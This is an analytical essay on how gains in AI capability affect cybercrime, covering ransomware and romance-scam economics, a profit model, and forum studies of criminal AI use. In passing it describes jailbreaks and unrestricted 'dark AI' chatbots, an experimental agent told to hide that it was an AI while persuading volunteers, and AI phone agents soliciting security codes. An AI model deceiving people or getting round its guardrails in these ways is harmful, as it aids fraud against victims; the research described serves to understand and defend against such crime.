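# When Gains in AI Capability Lead to More Cybercrime

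## How cybercrime earns money and when a new tool pays

Cybercrime is crime committed through or against computers. *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), an assessment by the European Union's police agency, Europol, identifies financial gain as the dominant motive for cyber-attacks and fraud as the fastest-growing area of organised crime. Cyber-attacks and fraud have always taken a lot of human work, because people have had to write the malicious software and deceptive messages, keep the servers running, talk to the victims and move the money.

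AI models can write, translate and program on request, so they can do a growing part of that work. Some operate as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little human input. Europol describes criminal use of agents as still developing, but criminals already use AI to help write code and to script conversations for fraudulent call centres.

The companies that make these models try to prevent such uses with guardrails, which train the models to refuse harmful requests and filter such requests out. Guardrails offer less protection when a company publishes an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run outside the company's monitoring. Sellers on the dark web, the part of the internet that people reach through anonymising software, also offer language models with the filters removed.

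How much extra crime results from gains in AI capability depends as much on economics as on technology. A criminal has reason to adopt a tool if it raises income, but earning that income takes several steps, and the tool may improve only some of them.

### An extortion, step by step

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that only a key held by the criminals can unlock them. *Mapping the Ransomware Payment Ecosystem* (Brammer, 2022) divides the business into six phases: the attack, the negotiation, the payment, hiding the money trail, cashing out, and reinvesting in the next attack. The case of Aleksei Volkov, a Russian whom a US court sentenced to 81 months in prison in March 2026, shows the people and sums involved in most of these phases.

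Extortionists first need initial access, a foothold in a victim's network. Volkov was an access broker, a specialist who breaks in and sells the foothold to others. *Russian Citizen Sentenced to Prison for Hacking into U.S. Companies*, from the U.S. Department of Justice, describes how he looked for weaknesses in company networks and passed the access to buyers, among them a ransomware group named Yanluowang. *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem* (2023), by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency, reports that most criminals gather access in bulk, by scanning the internet for unpatched devices or buying stolen passwords, and only then pick out the businesses that look able to pay.

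Yanluowang's operators then stole the victims' data, encrypted it and demanded a ransom in cryptocurrency. To add pressure, they made harassing calls to executives and flooded company networks with traffic, according to CyberScoop's *Russian national pleads guilty to breaking into networks for Yanluowang ransomware attacks*. A victim who agrees to pay often owns no cryptocurrency. In that case, Brammer explains, the victim or a specialist response firm buys some through an exchange and sends it to the criminals' digital wallet.

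The partners then divide the money. Two of Yanluowang's victims paid a total of about $1.5 million, and Volkov's cut was more than $256,000, or roughly 17%, according to The Record's *Russian hacker to plead guilty to aiding Yanluowang ransomware group* (2025). Volkov also took $1,000 in bitcoin up front, according to Cyber Daily's *Russian initial access broker pleads guilty to hacking charges in US court* (2025).

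The last step is cash-out, turning stolen data, access or payments into money that the criminal can spend safely. Doing this without being traced is the hard part. The Yanluowang partners split the ransoms through numerous cryptocurrency transactions to hide their source, but the FBI still followed the payments to an exchange account that Volkov had verified with a Russian passport. Many criminals therefore pay professional launderers. Some run mixers, services that blend many users' coins so that the trail is harder to follow, and others run exchanges that make few checks on their customers. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) cites an estimate by the analysis firm Chainalysis that launderers handled more than $82 billion of illicit cryptocurrency in 2025, of which Chinese-language networks processed $16.1 billion.

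Criminals can buy or rent almost every step in this chain from other criminals, a trade known as crime-as-a-service. Its best-known form is ransomware-as-a-service, in which a core group maintains the encryption software, a negotiation portal and a website for leaking stolen data, while customers, called affiliates, carry out the attacks. The affiliates keep most of the proceeds. At Qilin, a dominant ransomware brand in 2025, they kept 80–85% of each ransom, according to Europol. A chart in Europol's *Ransomware groups business structure* places negotiators, recruiters and legal teams inside the organisation, and access brokers, hosting and money laundering among the outside suppliers.

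Garg and Dev point out in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks* that a crime that depends on several suppliers is only as reliable as the weakest of them. A group with excellent break-in software still earns nothing if its launderer disappears with the money.

### A scam, step by step

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger befriends or courts the victim online for weeks and then recommends an investment that does not exist. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders and five victims of these scams for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. Most of the insiders were survivors of human trafficking whom gangs had forced to work in guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. The paper divides the scam into three stages called Hook, Line and Sinker.

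In the Hook, low-level workers register social media accounts with bought identities and send out messages in bulk, often pretending to have the wrong number. They ask early about age, job, family and investment experience, and the team drops anyone who seems poor, sceptical or slow to reply. In the Line, the courtship stage, workers follow scripts and play a fixed persona, such as a successful woman in the beauty industry, and bring up investing only gradually. If the victim insists on a video call, the group may use face-swapping software or have someone stand in briefly.

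Once the victim trusts the persona, the worker must hand the case to senior staff for the Sinker. They sign the victim up to a fake trading platform, which one survivor said a gang could buy ready-made for a little over $200. The platform shows early gains and often lets the victim withdraw some real money, which makes it convincing. The group then presses for larger deposits. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the platform shows invented fees or a frozen account, and the group extracts further payments until the victim has nothing left or gives up. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars each. Launderers then pass the proceeds through long chains of transactions.

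In one such division in Myanmar, with about 300 people, about 87% of the staff worked on the Hook and the Line, which consist of scripted text conversation, work that AI could change. The other 13%, around 40 people, handled the Sinker, management, laundering and the technical systems.

### Capability, adoption, crimes and losses

Discussions of AI and crime often fail to distinguish between what a tool can do, whether criminals use it, how many crimes they commit, and how much money people lose. A change in one does not necessarily change the next.

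A capability gain is an improvement in what a model can do, how often it succeeds, or what a success costs. Gressel and colleagues measured one by having 22 volunteers exchange text messages for seven days with two partners they believed to be human. One partner was an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of them and the human partners 18%. The comparison makes the agent look somewhat better than it is, because the human partners were university staff with six hours of training, whereas real scammers have months of practice, and installing an app is a much smaller request than handing over savings. Even so, the agent could do the work of the Line well enough to be useful to a scam manager.

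Adoption means regularly using a tool in crime that earns money, not just trying it out. All 34 insiders whom the same researchers interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily, mostly to translate, polish messages and draft replies that a worker then pasted into the chat, but none described a compound that had automated the whole courtship. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying to use a model. Guardrails do not seem to have been much of an obstacle. A one-sentence instruction was enough to make the agent in the trial conceal that it was an AI, and three widely used moderation filters flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations that the researchers fed them, probably because each friendly message looks innocent on its own.

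The number of crimes can also rise without criminals earning much more. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports Chainalysis's finding that claimed ransomware attacks rose by 50% in 2025 while the share of victims who paid fell to 28%, the lowest on record. Chainalysis had traced about $820 million in payments for the year and expected the total to reach $900 million as it identified more, which would be close to the revised 2024 figure of $892 million. Many counts of attacks are incomplete because they rely on the sites where gangs name their victims. The NCSC and National Crime Agency caution that victims who pay do not appear there.

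Victims can lose much more than criminals earn. In the Yanluowang case, the attackers demanded $24 million in all and two victims paid about $1.5 million, but Volkov agreed to pay nearly $9.2 million in restitution for the victims' actual losses. Some of the companies had to shut down operations temporarily. Because an attack can be expensive for others even when it earns the attackers nothing, a tool that only produced more failed extortion attempts would do harm without making crime more profitable.

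### A model of when a tool pays

A simple formula shows how these pieces fit together. Suppose a criminal group makes *n* attempts in a week. Each attempt costs *c*, and a share *p* of them succeed. Each success is worth *V* to the group after its partners, suppliers and launderers have taken their cuts. The group has the time and staff to negotiate with and collect from at most *K* victims a week, which is its capacity limit. Its weekly profit is then

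profit = *V* × min(*np*, *K*) − *nc*

where min(*np*, *K*) is whichever is smaller, the number of successes or the number of victims the group can handle.

The cost *c* includes software, labour, accounts that platforms shut down, the effort of getting round guardrails, and some allowance for the risk of prison. An attack counts as a success only if the victim pays, which is much rarer than a successful break-in. For ransomware, *p* is therefore the chance of breaking in multiplied by the chance that the victim then pays. If 28% of victims pay, an AI tool that broke into every network it tried would still have a success rate of only 28%, and better hacking could not raise it further.

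Below the capacity limit, an attempt is worth making on average if *pV* is greater than *c*, so the break-even success rate is *c*/*V*. That rate can be very small, which is why methods that nearly always fail can still be profitable.

In an invented example, a group makes 10 attempts a week at $50 each, succeeds 5% of the time and collects $5,000 per success. It averages half a victim a week, so its income is $2,500, its costs are $500 and its profit is $2,000. An AI tool would let the group make 100 attempts a week at $20 each, or $2,000 in total, for the same payoff per success. The tool would break even at a success rate of $20/$5,000, or 0.4%.

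At 0.4%, however, the group would be giving up $2,000 a week in exchange for nothing. The tool beats the old method only above 0.8%, where its income passes $4,000. This is the switching threshold, the success rate at which a new tool earns more than the method a criminal already uses. In general, while the capacity limit is out of reach,

switching threshold = *c*/*V* + (profit of the old method)/(*nV*)

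The first part is the break-even rate, and the second covers the cost of abandoning a working business. In the example, each is 0.4%.

A lower price alone may not be enough to make a gang switch to the tool. If the price fell by half, to $10 an attempt, the break-even rate would also halve, to 0.2%, but the switching threshold would fall only from 0.8% to 0.6%. Even if the tool were free, the threshold would be 0.4%, because the tool would still have to replace the $2,000 earned by the old method. In the scam compounds, the old method is the labor of trafficked workers. The gang pays them very little, which raises the profit an agent would have to beat, even if it wrote better messages than they do.

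Not everyone faces the higher threshold. A newcomer with no criminal income to give up needs only to break even or, more realistically, to earn more than an honest job would pay. An established group with idle staff could run the tool alongside its old method, so it would also need only to break even. A tool can therefore be worth using for a beginner but not for a professional who would have to give up existing income to use it.

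Now suppose that the group can collect from only one victim a week.

| Success rate of the new tool | Average successes per week | Income | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.2 | $1,000 | $2,000 | −$1,000 |
| 0.4% (break-even) | 0.4 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| 0.8% (switching threshold) | 0.8 | $4,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 1% (capacity limit) | 1 | $5,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| 2% | 2 | $5,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 |

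Once the success rate passes 1%, a better tool adds victims but no income, because the group breaks into more networks, or wins the trust of more people, than it can turn into money. It can still save money by making fewer attempts. At a success rate of 2%, 50 attempts are enough to find the one victim it can make money from, which cuts costs to $1,000 and raises profit to $4,000. But while *V* and *K* stay the same, the group cannot earn more than $5,000 a week, however much better it gets at finding and deceiving victims.

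Collecting has become the bottleneck, the step that limits how much of the crime a group can do, so improving other steps adds little. There is some evidence that real groups have such a step. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues throughout the interviews that only senior specialists work as the Sinker, because one clumsy conversation can waste weeks of courtship. In the Myanmar division, automating the jobs of the other 87% would leave the same 40 or so people to do all the collecting, managing and laundering. Hiring more of them is not simple either. Lusthaus's *The Cybercrime Industry*, which draws on almost 250 interviews with police, security professionals and former cybercriminals, describes an industry whose members often know each other only by nickname and cannot take a cheating partner to court.

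The limit can change, though. Some ransomware platforms sell help with negotiation, and in August 2025 the group DragonForce announced a service that analyses stolen data and prepares call scripts and letters for the extortionist, according to Europol. An AI model that could bargain with victims as well as a specialist would raise *K*. This would help a group at its limit far more than another improvement in break-ins. Gressel and colleagues expect humans to keep handling the final extraction even as the earlier stages become automatic, but this forecast rests on what insiders were willing to delegate by 2025.

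The formula treats *V* and *p* as fixed, but in practice both may fall as more criminals compete for the same victims. It also uses averages, so a group that cannot keep a surplus victim waiting until the following week will earn less than the table suggests. Finally, it assumes that the group knows *p*, which nobody does at first, so a tool can pass the switching threshold some time before criminals find out. If the invented tool succeeds 1% of the time, a week's trial of 100 attempts has about a 37% chance of producing no victims. The group would have spent $2,000 and might reasonably go back to the old method.

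### Three views of what happens next

There are three main views of how crime responds to a capability gain, and they differ on which part of the formula matters most. The first is that business problems hold cybercrime back, so better technical tools add little. *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, describes one of these problems, tedious upkeep. The second is that criminals stay with a method while it pays, then switch in large numbers over a short time when it stops paying or something clearly better appears. The third is that every fall in cost or failure rate adds some crime, because criminals differ and somebody is always close to the threshold. Garg and Dev reason this way when they argue that AI will lower the costs of cybercrime, raise its returns and so draw more people into it.

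Much of the disagreement is about whether groups are already at capacity. If most are, the first view is right about existing gangs, at least until AI can negotiate, launder money or manage people. Garg and Dev think AI may help with those tasks too, by letting groups do for themselves what they now buy from unreliable suppliers.

The second and third views differ mainly on how similar criminals are to one another. Suppose a thousand groups all had the switching threshold of 0.8% from the example. An improvement from 0.5% to 0.7% would then cause none of them to switch, and an improvement from 0.7% to 0.9% would cause all of them to. If their thresholds were spread evenly between 0.1% and 2%, about a hundred groups would switch after each improvement. Groups may also switch when the tool hasn't improved, because their thresholds can change. If better defences halved the success rate of the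 old method in the example, its profit would drop to $750 a week and the switching threshold to 0.55%. A tool at 0.6%, previously a poor choice, would then be a good one.

An AI mistake that only wastes one cheap attempt lowers *p* a little, and a group can make up for it by making more attempts. A mistake that alerts the victim's security staff, loses a victim who was about to pay or leads the police to the group costs far more than $20, and more attempts add to the losses. Whether AI's unreliability does much to limit crime depends on which kind of mistake it tends to make, and at which step.

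## The view that business problems, not technical skill, limit cybercrime

Researchers at the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde have argued in a series of papers that a lack of technical skill seldom limits cybercriminals. Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl apply similar reasoning to ransomware in *Beyond the Hype*, an August 2026 commentary published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank.

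These writers argue that working code was already cheap or free before AI could write it, and that criminals have more trouble keeping servers online, finding partners who don't cheat, looking after customers and collecting the money safely. None of the writers denies that criminals use AI or that it saves some of them time.

### Crime as a start-up without investors

*Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) treats cybercriminals as entrepreneurs. Its six-stage framework explains why some new crimes grow large and others never get going. The stages are preconditions, barriers to entry, pathways to scale, bottlenecks, weak defenders and saturation. A gain in AI capability could affect any of them, with very different results depending on which.

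Preconditions are whatever must exist before anyone can attempt the crime. Present-day ransomware, for example, needs a currency that victims can send to a stranger without going through a bank. Businesses can create preconditions by adopting AI. If they connect a chatbot to their customer records or put carelessly written AI code online, they give criminals something new to attack. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) note in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* that many of AI's first effects on crime may come from such changes in the targets.

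A lack of skill or resources keeps newcomers out of cybercrime. A coding assistant might lower the skill barrier, but a beginner would still have to find someone to launder the money. In the profit formula, lower barriers change the number of groups more than what each group earns.

A pathway to scale is a way of repeating a method that has worked once. Ransomware groups found one by recruiting affiliates. AI agents could provide another by letting a group make more attempts at a lower cost per attempt. The group would then be limited by other steps, such as negotiation, unless agents could take those over.

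Crimes also need the police, platforms and companies' security staff to be absent or unable to keep up. Many defences detect repetition, such as the same wording in thousands of emails. AI can make these defences less effective by wording every message differently.

Saturation sets in when criminals have used up the easy victims or are competing for the same resources. A capability gain can make this happen sooner, even as it lets each group do more. If agents made it easy to run ransomware or denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it fails, Hughes and colleagues would expect rival groups to start fighting at once over infected machines, hosting and customers.

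Criminals also go through these stages without outside money. In a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of Cambridge's security researchers, the same researchers point out that a malware gang cannot raise venture capital or sell shares, so it has to pay for wages and new products out of its profits. They compare this to running a technology start-up with "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". A failed trial like the $2,000 one in the earlier example therefore hurts a gang living from week to week much more than it would a company with investors.

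One reader objected in the comments that cloud computing had made such ventures cheap to start, and cheap to restart after the police seize a server. The same is true of AI to some extent, because a subscription costs little, though rebuilding a working criminal business around AI costs much more.

### Why code is rarely the scarce part

In April 2020 a 17-year-old in Lincolnshire, England, copied the website of a gift-voucher company and bought Google adverts to put his version first in searches. He made £6,000 in a week. When the police arrested him, they found 12,000 credit card numbers on his computer and traced £323,000 that had passed through 197 PayPal accounts. The police and the judge both called the fraud sophisticated. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A "sophisticated attack"?*, call it run-of-the-mill, except that somebody got caught. Imitating a website is easy, buying adverts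 is ordinary marketing, and spreading the money over 197 accounts to avoid attention was a standard tactic that required bookkeeping rather than hacking.

Collier and Clayton argue that almost everyone involved has a reason to exaggerate the skill behind an attack. Exaggeration makes victims look less negligent, helps security firms sell more products, and gives the police an excuse when they catch nobody. Few people discover new types of attack, and most of those work for universities, security companies or governments. Others package known attacks into tools. The people who do most of the direct harm buy or copy these tools, often without understanding them. Phishing kits, ready-made web pages that trick people into typing in their passwords, had barely changed in 15 years. An AI model that writes phishing pages therefore gives criminals something they could already get easily.

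One exception is a flaw in Log4j, a component of much business software, that researchers made public in 2021. Exploiting it took so little skill that attackers were breaking into very large numbers of systems within hours. Collier and Clayton describe such cases as fairly rare. AI models that search software for flaws could make them more common, and the argument that business problems limit cybercrime would then have to rest on what criminals do with the extra victims.

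Upkeep matters because of how the trade developed. According to Hughes and colleagues, early criminal tools were hard to use, so buyers paid for help setting them up. Sellers eventually found that they could earn more by running the tool themselves and charging for access. This was easier for customers, but sellers then had to keep maintaining servers, chasing payments and answering complaints. Collier and colleagues interviewed people who ran booters, websites that rent out denial-of-service attacks, and found that the tedium led to burnout and to operators closing their services, which can happen even when the code still works.

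Extortionists also have to help their victims pay. Many victims who wanted to pay a ransom did not know how to buy Bitcoin or reach a dark web page, so criminals set up help services and simplified the process. Collier and Clayton note that even small inconveniences like these can seriously hurt a criminal business. Cashing out creates more routine work, because payment companies close suspicious accounts and somebody has to keep opening new ones and moving money between them.

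The same paper, written before ChatGPT existed, observes that few criminal service providers know how to automate the boring parts of the work, and that those who do gain a huge advantage. They often rent their systems to less capable rivals, who become their affiliates. On this reasoning, AI that can reliably handle system administration could increase cybercrime more than AI that is brilliant at hacking.

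### More victims than a group can handle

Lyne and MacColl argue that so many organisations have poor security that the supply of victims is effectively unlimited. Criminals find a method that works and stay with it, and when ransomware did change, the main changes were in how groups organised themselves and chose their targets. RUSI therefore expects that AI tools such as Anthropic's Mythos, which can find technical vulnerabilities, will add to an already abundant supply of targets without much changing the number of ransomware victims.

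Their example is Cl0p, a ransomware group that exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a program that organisations use to transfer files. In one campaign, Cl0p obtained data on more than a thousand victims and then apparently had trouble managing them all. In terms of the formula, the number of successes had passed the capacity limit. The evidence for this trouble is limited to press reports of signs of it, and doesn't measure how much it harmed the group. Still, the case shows how one software flaw can produce victims much faster than a group can hire negotiators.

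Extra victims are still worth something, however, because a group can choose the most valuable among them, as many real extortionists already do. Suppose the hypothetical group from the profit example can collect from only one victim a week, and that victims' values are spread evenly between $0 and $10,000. With one victim available each week, the group makes an average of $5,000 a week. If it has four to choose from and can tell which is worth the most, it averages $8,000, and with nine it averages $9,000. Better break-in tools therefore keep raising income after the group has reached its limit, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

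A group can also sell access to victims it has no time to extort, as access brokers do. The combined capacity of all extortion groups then becomes the limit that matters, and it can grow if new groups form. RUSI's argument is therefore strongest where experienced negotiators and money launderers are hard to find, and weaker where anyone with a list of victims can start an extortion group.

Lyne and MacColl also discuss JADEPUFFER, a reported case of ransomware in which an AI agent carried out much of the attack. The agent took over some of the technical work, but a human still did most of the management, including choosing the targets, building the infrastructure and supervising each stage.

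### What forum users said about AI, 2022 to 2025

Hughes and colleagues looked for the effects of AI in CrimeBB, an archive at Cambridge of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels, going back more than 15 years. They searched it for AI terms and product names and found 808,526 discussion threads. They then removed threads that began before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which left 97,895 threads running up to 10 December 2025. The search terms included everyday words such as "model" and "prompt", so the number of threads is a poor measure of how many criminals were using AI.

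The researchers drew three samples. They picked 300 threads at random, spread over time and across forums, and another 300 spread across topics that a statistical model had identified. They also used an open-weight language model to search the whole collection for threads about AI-assisted coding and hacking, which gave them 2,603 more. Two researchers analysed all 3,203 threads by hand, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions.

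About 80% of the threads that the language model flagged were relevant, but someone reading only those would have thought that forum members mostly used AI for programming. The random samples were essential because they included far more common uses that the model had missed entirely.

The researchers compared what they read with two imagined futures. In the more dramatic one, which the paper calls the Stand-Alone Complex after the Japanese animated series *Ghost in the Shell*, agents do most of the work now divided among access brokers, hosting providers and affiliates. One person could then buy a "crime gang in a box" and live off the income. Even then, people would have to repair unreliable tools and stay ahead of the police and competitors.

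They call the milder future Vibercrime, after "vibe coding", which means telling an AI model in ordinary language what a program should do and paying little attention to how the code works. In this scenario, skilled criminals become somewhat more productive. Beginners can start more easily, but many of them sell poor products they cannot maintain. The main criminal business models stay the same.

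By the end of 2025, the researchers had found some signs of both futures and concluded that even Vibercrime might be an exaggeration. Coding assistants helped beginners little, because ready-made scripts were easier to use and people who could not program could not tell which part of the AI's code had failed or ask for the right correction. Many newcomers had also joined the forums to socialize, and an AI tutor could not give them a reputation or a place in a community.

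People who could already program did save time by using chatbots to look up errors and write routine code, much as they had previously used search engines, though they spent some of that time checking the results. Most of the successes they described were in their legitimate jobs or hobbies. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new vulnerability or meaningfully improve malware. They also found almost no talk of using AI agents for the logistics of crime, such as setting up servers, managing networks of infected computers or cashing out, where their theory predicts the largest gains.

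"Dark AI" products, which sellers advertise as chatbots without restrictions, attracted a lot of attention but few satisfied users. People asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking and posted conversations in which the chatbot talked about crime in general terms, but hardly anyone described using one to build something that worked. People who said they had developed one much-publicised product admitted that it was just an unrestricted version of ChatGPT, and that anyone could get the same results with a well-known jailbreak (wording that makes a model ignore its guardrails).

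Guardrails did more good than the researchers, who are critical of the AI industry, seem to have expected. From late 2024, forum users complained that jailbreaks were getting hard to find and often stopped working within a week. Some moved to open-weight models, where old jailbreaks keep working, but they found these models slower and less capable, and needed powerful computers to run them. These obstacles would not stop a determined criminal, but they made it harder to build a large operation on a commercial model, because the operation could break down every few days.

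Guardrails did little to hinder the romance-baiting agent that Gressel and colleagues tested, but such a scammer asks a model only for friendly conversation. A beginner who wants working malware has to make a recognisably harmful request. An experienced programmer can split the job into ordinary-looking requests and may not need a jailbreak, so guardrails probably hold back beginners most.

The clearest adoption of AI was in schemes that were already heavily automated and earned very little per unit. Some forum members make advertising money by filling websites with low-quality articles and pushing them up Google's rankings, and they readily adopted AI to write the articles. Others used it to generate e-books to sell or material for social media bots. Small schemes like these typically earned a few hundred dollars a week and required a fair amount of copying, editing and disguising the machine-written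 text.

AI also damaged these businesses. From 2024 the website owners reported falling income, which they blamed on people asking chatbots instead of searching and on the AI summaries Google had begun to show above its results. Many responded by producing even more pages, which added to the competition. They had a working tool and used it widely, but they did not become much richer, because the value of each page was falling.

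### The view from more selective forums

Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anyone can join. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, included some that are harder to join. They searched discussions from January to July 2025 through Flare Systems, a company that monitors criminal forums, and found 12,707 threads. After reviewing a summary of each, they kept 163 conversations from 21 forums, with 2,264 messages by 1,661 people. About 45% of the conversations came from XSS and Exploit.in, which vet their members. The researchers judged that almost a third of the conversations showed a high level of technical expertise.

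They nevertheless concluded that criminals were still experimenting with AI out of curiosity, and that only a small core of innovators had expertise. Members mentioned 27 AI products made for crime, but only six more than twice, and experienced users dismissed several as jailbroken ChatGPT under another name. As in the Cambridge data, people doubted the quality of AI-written code and looked for ways around the guardrails of mainstream models.

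Much of the hesitation was about trust. One forum member warned that the seller of an AI calling service could use a backdoor to copy every password his customers stole. Others assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic pass information to the police, and advised people to remove anything revealing from their questions, including folder names. Criminals cannot sue a seller who cheats them, so they are slower to adopt even good products.

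The selective forums, however, showed more commercial interest in automation. In March 2025, members of Exploit.in asked for a section on AI, several of them saying it was already part of their daily work, and the administrators created one. Two months later, a seller there offered an AI system that would phone victims, talk to them like a human and ask for security codes. Members of other forums discussed agents that could negotiate with ransomware victims unsupervised. If such agents worked, they would directly ease the business bottleneck.

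An advertisement is weak evidence that a product works as promised, particularly in a market with so many fakes. Dupont and colleagues also read far fewer threads than Hughes and colleagues, and chose ones about the malicious use of AI, so their sample cannot show how common such projects were. Still, the advertisements show that people were trying to sell automation for dealing with victims, while the open forums had almost no trade in agents for running the business side of crime.

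### Low adoption can have other causes

If few criminals were seriously using AI by 2025, the reason may have been business problems, or the models may not have been good enough. The forum posts contain a lot of evidence for the second explanation. Users complained that AI wrote faulty code, lost track of large projects and called functions that did not exist. Better models can fix these technical failures. If that explanation is right, low adoption would suggest that AI had not yet reached the switching threshold, and would be little evidence of what happens once it does.

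Cases in which the technology worked but income still failed to keep pace support the business explanation more directly. The website owners and Cl0p are two such cases, although Cl0p's success came from a software flaw, not AI. They are good examples of saturation and of a capacity limit, but two cases cannot show that most criminal groups are in the same position.

Professional groups are also hard to observe. Lusthaus describes some of them as criminal firms, citing DarkSide and REvil, the groups behind the 2021 ransomware attacks on Colonial Pipeline and Kaseya. A firm with its own programmers has little reason to ask strangers for advice on a public forum. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that forum data can miss such groups. For example, companies and police forces had reported criminals using AI-generated voices and video to defraud businesses, but people on the forums they studied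 mostly discussed news stories about such frauds. The researchers infer that only more professional operations were using the technique.

Successful users may also keep quiet, since a method is worth more while competitors don't know about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that criminals like to boast and that someone would have started selling tools or guides if AI had brought large gains. This argument is reasonable for anything that can be packaged and sold, as most past criminal tools were, but less convincing for an advantage that depends on a group's own data and staff. Forums may also be getting less useful as a source. Their users complain of falling traffic and AI-written posts, and some communities may have moved to Telegram or Discord.

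A lack of discussion is difficult to interpret. Discussion of AI-written articles peaked early in the Cambridge data and then declined, and the researchers suggest that people may have stopped asking questions because the method worked. For malware and agents, they take the lack of discussion as a sign that little was happening. The two readings are compatible, since the articles produced an initial burst of shared advice and the agents never did. But a group that developed an agent privately would not have produced such a burst either.

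The biggest weakness of this evidence is that it predates the models released in 2026. The conversations that Dupont and colleagues studied ended in July 2025, and those in the Cambridge data ended in December of that year. Many of the complaints about coding date from 2024, when users typically copied code from a chatbot, ran it and tried to work out what had gone wrong. A coding agent can edit the files, run the program and correct its own errors, which removes part of the difficulty that defeated beginners. The finding about open-weight models will hold only while those models remain too weak or too slow to be useful. Hughes and colleagues limit their conclusion to the end of 2025 and say that a major innovation could break through in 2026.

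The business argument already assumes that code is easy to get, so better coding agents would not by themselves refute it. A better test would be whether AI starts to do the administrative work of keeping criminal services online, handling payments, answering customers and bargaining with victims. Legitimate companies are spending heavily to automate the same kinds of tasks, and Hughes and colleagues think new criminal markets are likely to emerge if they succeed. They also suggest that AI's largest effect on cybercrime may come through the job market, if layoffs push skilled programmers into fraud. Criminal groups would then gain capable staff, which better malware cannot provide.

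In August 2026, taking the newer models into account, Lyne and MacColl still thought widespread use of AI agents in ransomware was unlikely, as long as existing methods did not become much less profitable.

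## The view that criminals switch suddenly when their current methods stop paying

Hilt and McArdle, two researchers at the security company Trend Micro, argued in December 2025 that ransomware is already losing its appeal. Their argument appears in a summary of a longer paper called *VibeCrime* (unrelated to the "Vibercrime" scenario of Hughes and colleagues). They expect most criminals to keep experimenting with AI agents on a small scale until a leading group shows that a fully automated operation makes money. Others would then copy it very quickly.

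Trend Micro sells security software, and the summary ends by recommending the company's products as protection against this threat. The company gains if customers expect a surge, so its claim that older methods are failing needs checking against other figures, though most of those also come from companies that sell security services.

### Three laws of criminal adoption

The forecast rests on what Trend Micro calls the Three Laws of Cybercrime Adoption, which *Back to the Hype* had explained in spring 2024. Trend Micro's research group now uses the name TrendAI.

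The first law is that criminals want an easy life, meaning that they try to earn a given amount with as little effort and risk of prison as possible. Effort and risk both count towards *c* in the profit formula, so a cheap and capable tool may still not be worth adopting if it takes months to learn.

According to the second law, a new technology has to be better than the tools criminals already have, and they adopt it only if the return on investment is higher. This is close to the idea of a switching threshold, but return and profit are not quite the same. In the earlier example, the old method makes a profit of $2,000 a week on costs of $500, a return of 400%. At a success rate of 1%, the AI tool makes a profit of $3,000 on costs of $2,000, a return of only 150%. Leaving the capacity limit aside, it would need a success rate of 2% to match the old return. A gang that has to fund its work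 from last week's takings may well care about the return, while one with plenty of cash would prefer the larger profit.

TrendAI uses this law to explain why nobody seems to have made another serious attempt to train a criminal language model since WormGPT in 2023. Training is expensive, and criminals can jailbreak somebody else's model instead. In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* (2026), Ciancaglini and Sancho apply similar reasoning to malware that uses an AI model to generate new code while it is running. The AI company can disable such malware by cancelling the account it uses, and ordinary malware is better tested.

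The third law is that criminals prefer evolution to revolution. They improve a working business a little at a time because anything unfamiliar adds risk. McArdle's example, in Team Cymru's *Cybercrime Doesn't Reinvent Itself. It Optimizes*, is internet-connected household devices. As these spread, criminals used them as ordinary small computers to flood websites with traffic or to disguise where other attacks came from, both of which they already knew how to make money from. Some security researchers had predicted that criminals would hold smart televisions to ransom, but an owner could get round that with a factory reset.

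### The nexus event

Hilt and McArdle expect rapid adoption only when all three conditions hold at once. They call the resulting surge a "nexus event" and say it comes when existing business models bring diminishing returns. They cite the way cryptocurrency transformed ransomware as a precedent. In the formula, the switching threshold falls while the new tool's success rate rises to reach it.

A sudden surge can be reconciled with the third law if many criminals each make a cautious decision at the same time. Copying a group that is visibly getting rich from AI agents is much safer than being the first to build a business around them. ScamWatchHQ's *The Rise of Agentic AI*, which summarises the full paper, puts the nexus event under the third law for this reason. It quotes the researchers as saying that criminals can wait and copy whatever proves most effective.

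Some of McArdle's other statements don't suggest a coming surge. In Mitchell (2025), *Agentic AI set to turbocharge cybercrime automation*, he says the real risk is slow automation of attacks, not a sudden explosion of crime. He also told Team Cymru's podcast that ransomware currently pays so well that it discourages criminals from trying anything else, which seems to conflict with the claim that its decline has created the conditions for a nexus event. He may mean that automation will be slow at first and fast later, but then the forecast depends on when ransomware stops paying well enough to discourage alternatives.

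### Why adoption might come in a jump

Learning to use a new tool has a one-time cost, which a group recovers through higher weekly profits. Suppose the group in the example would lose four weeks' profit, or $8,000, while it learned to use the AI tool. At a success rate of 1%, the tool earns $1,000 a week more than the old method, so the group recovers its loss in eight weeks. At 0.85%, just above the switching threshold, the gain is only $250 a week and recovery takes 32 weeks. A group that expects the police or a rival to disrupt its plans within six months would therefore switch at a success rate of 1% but not at 0.85%.

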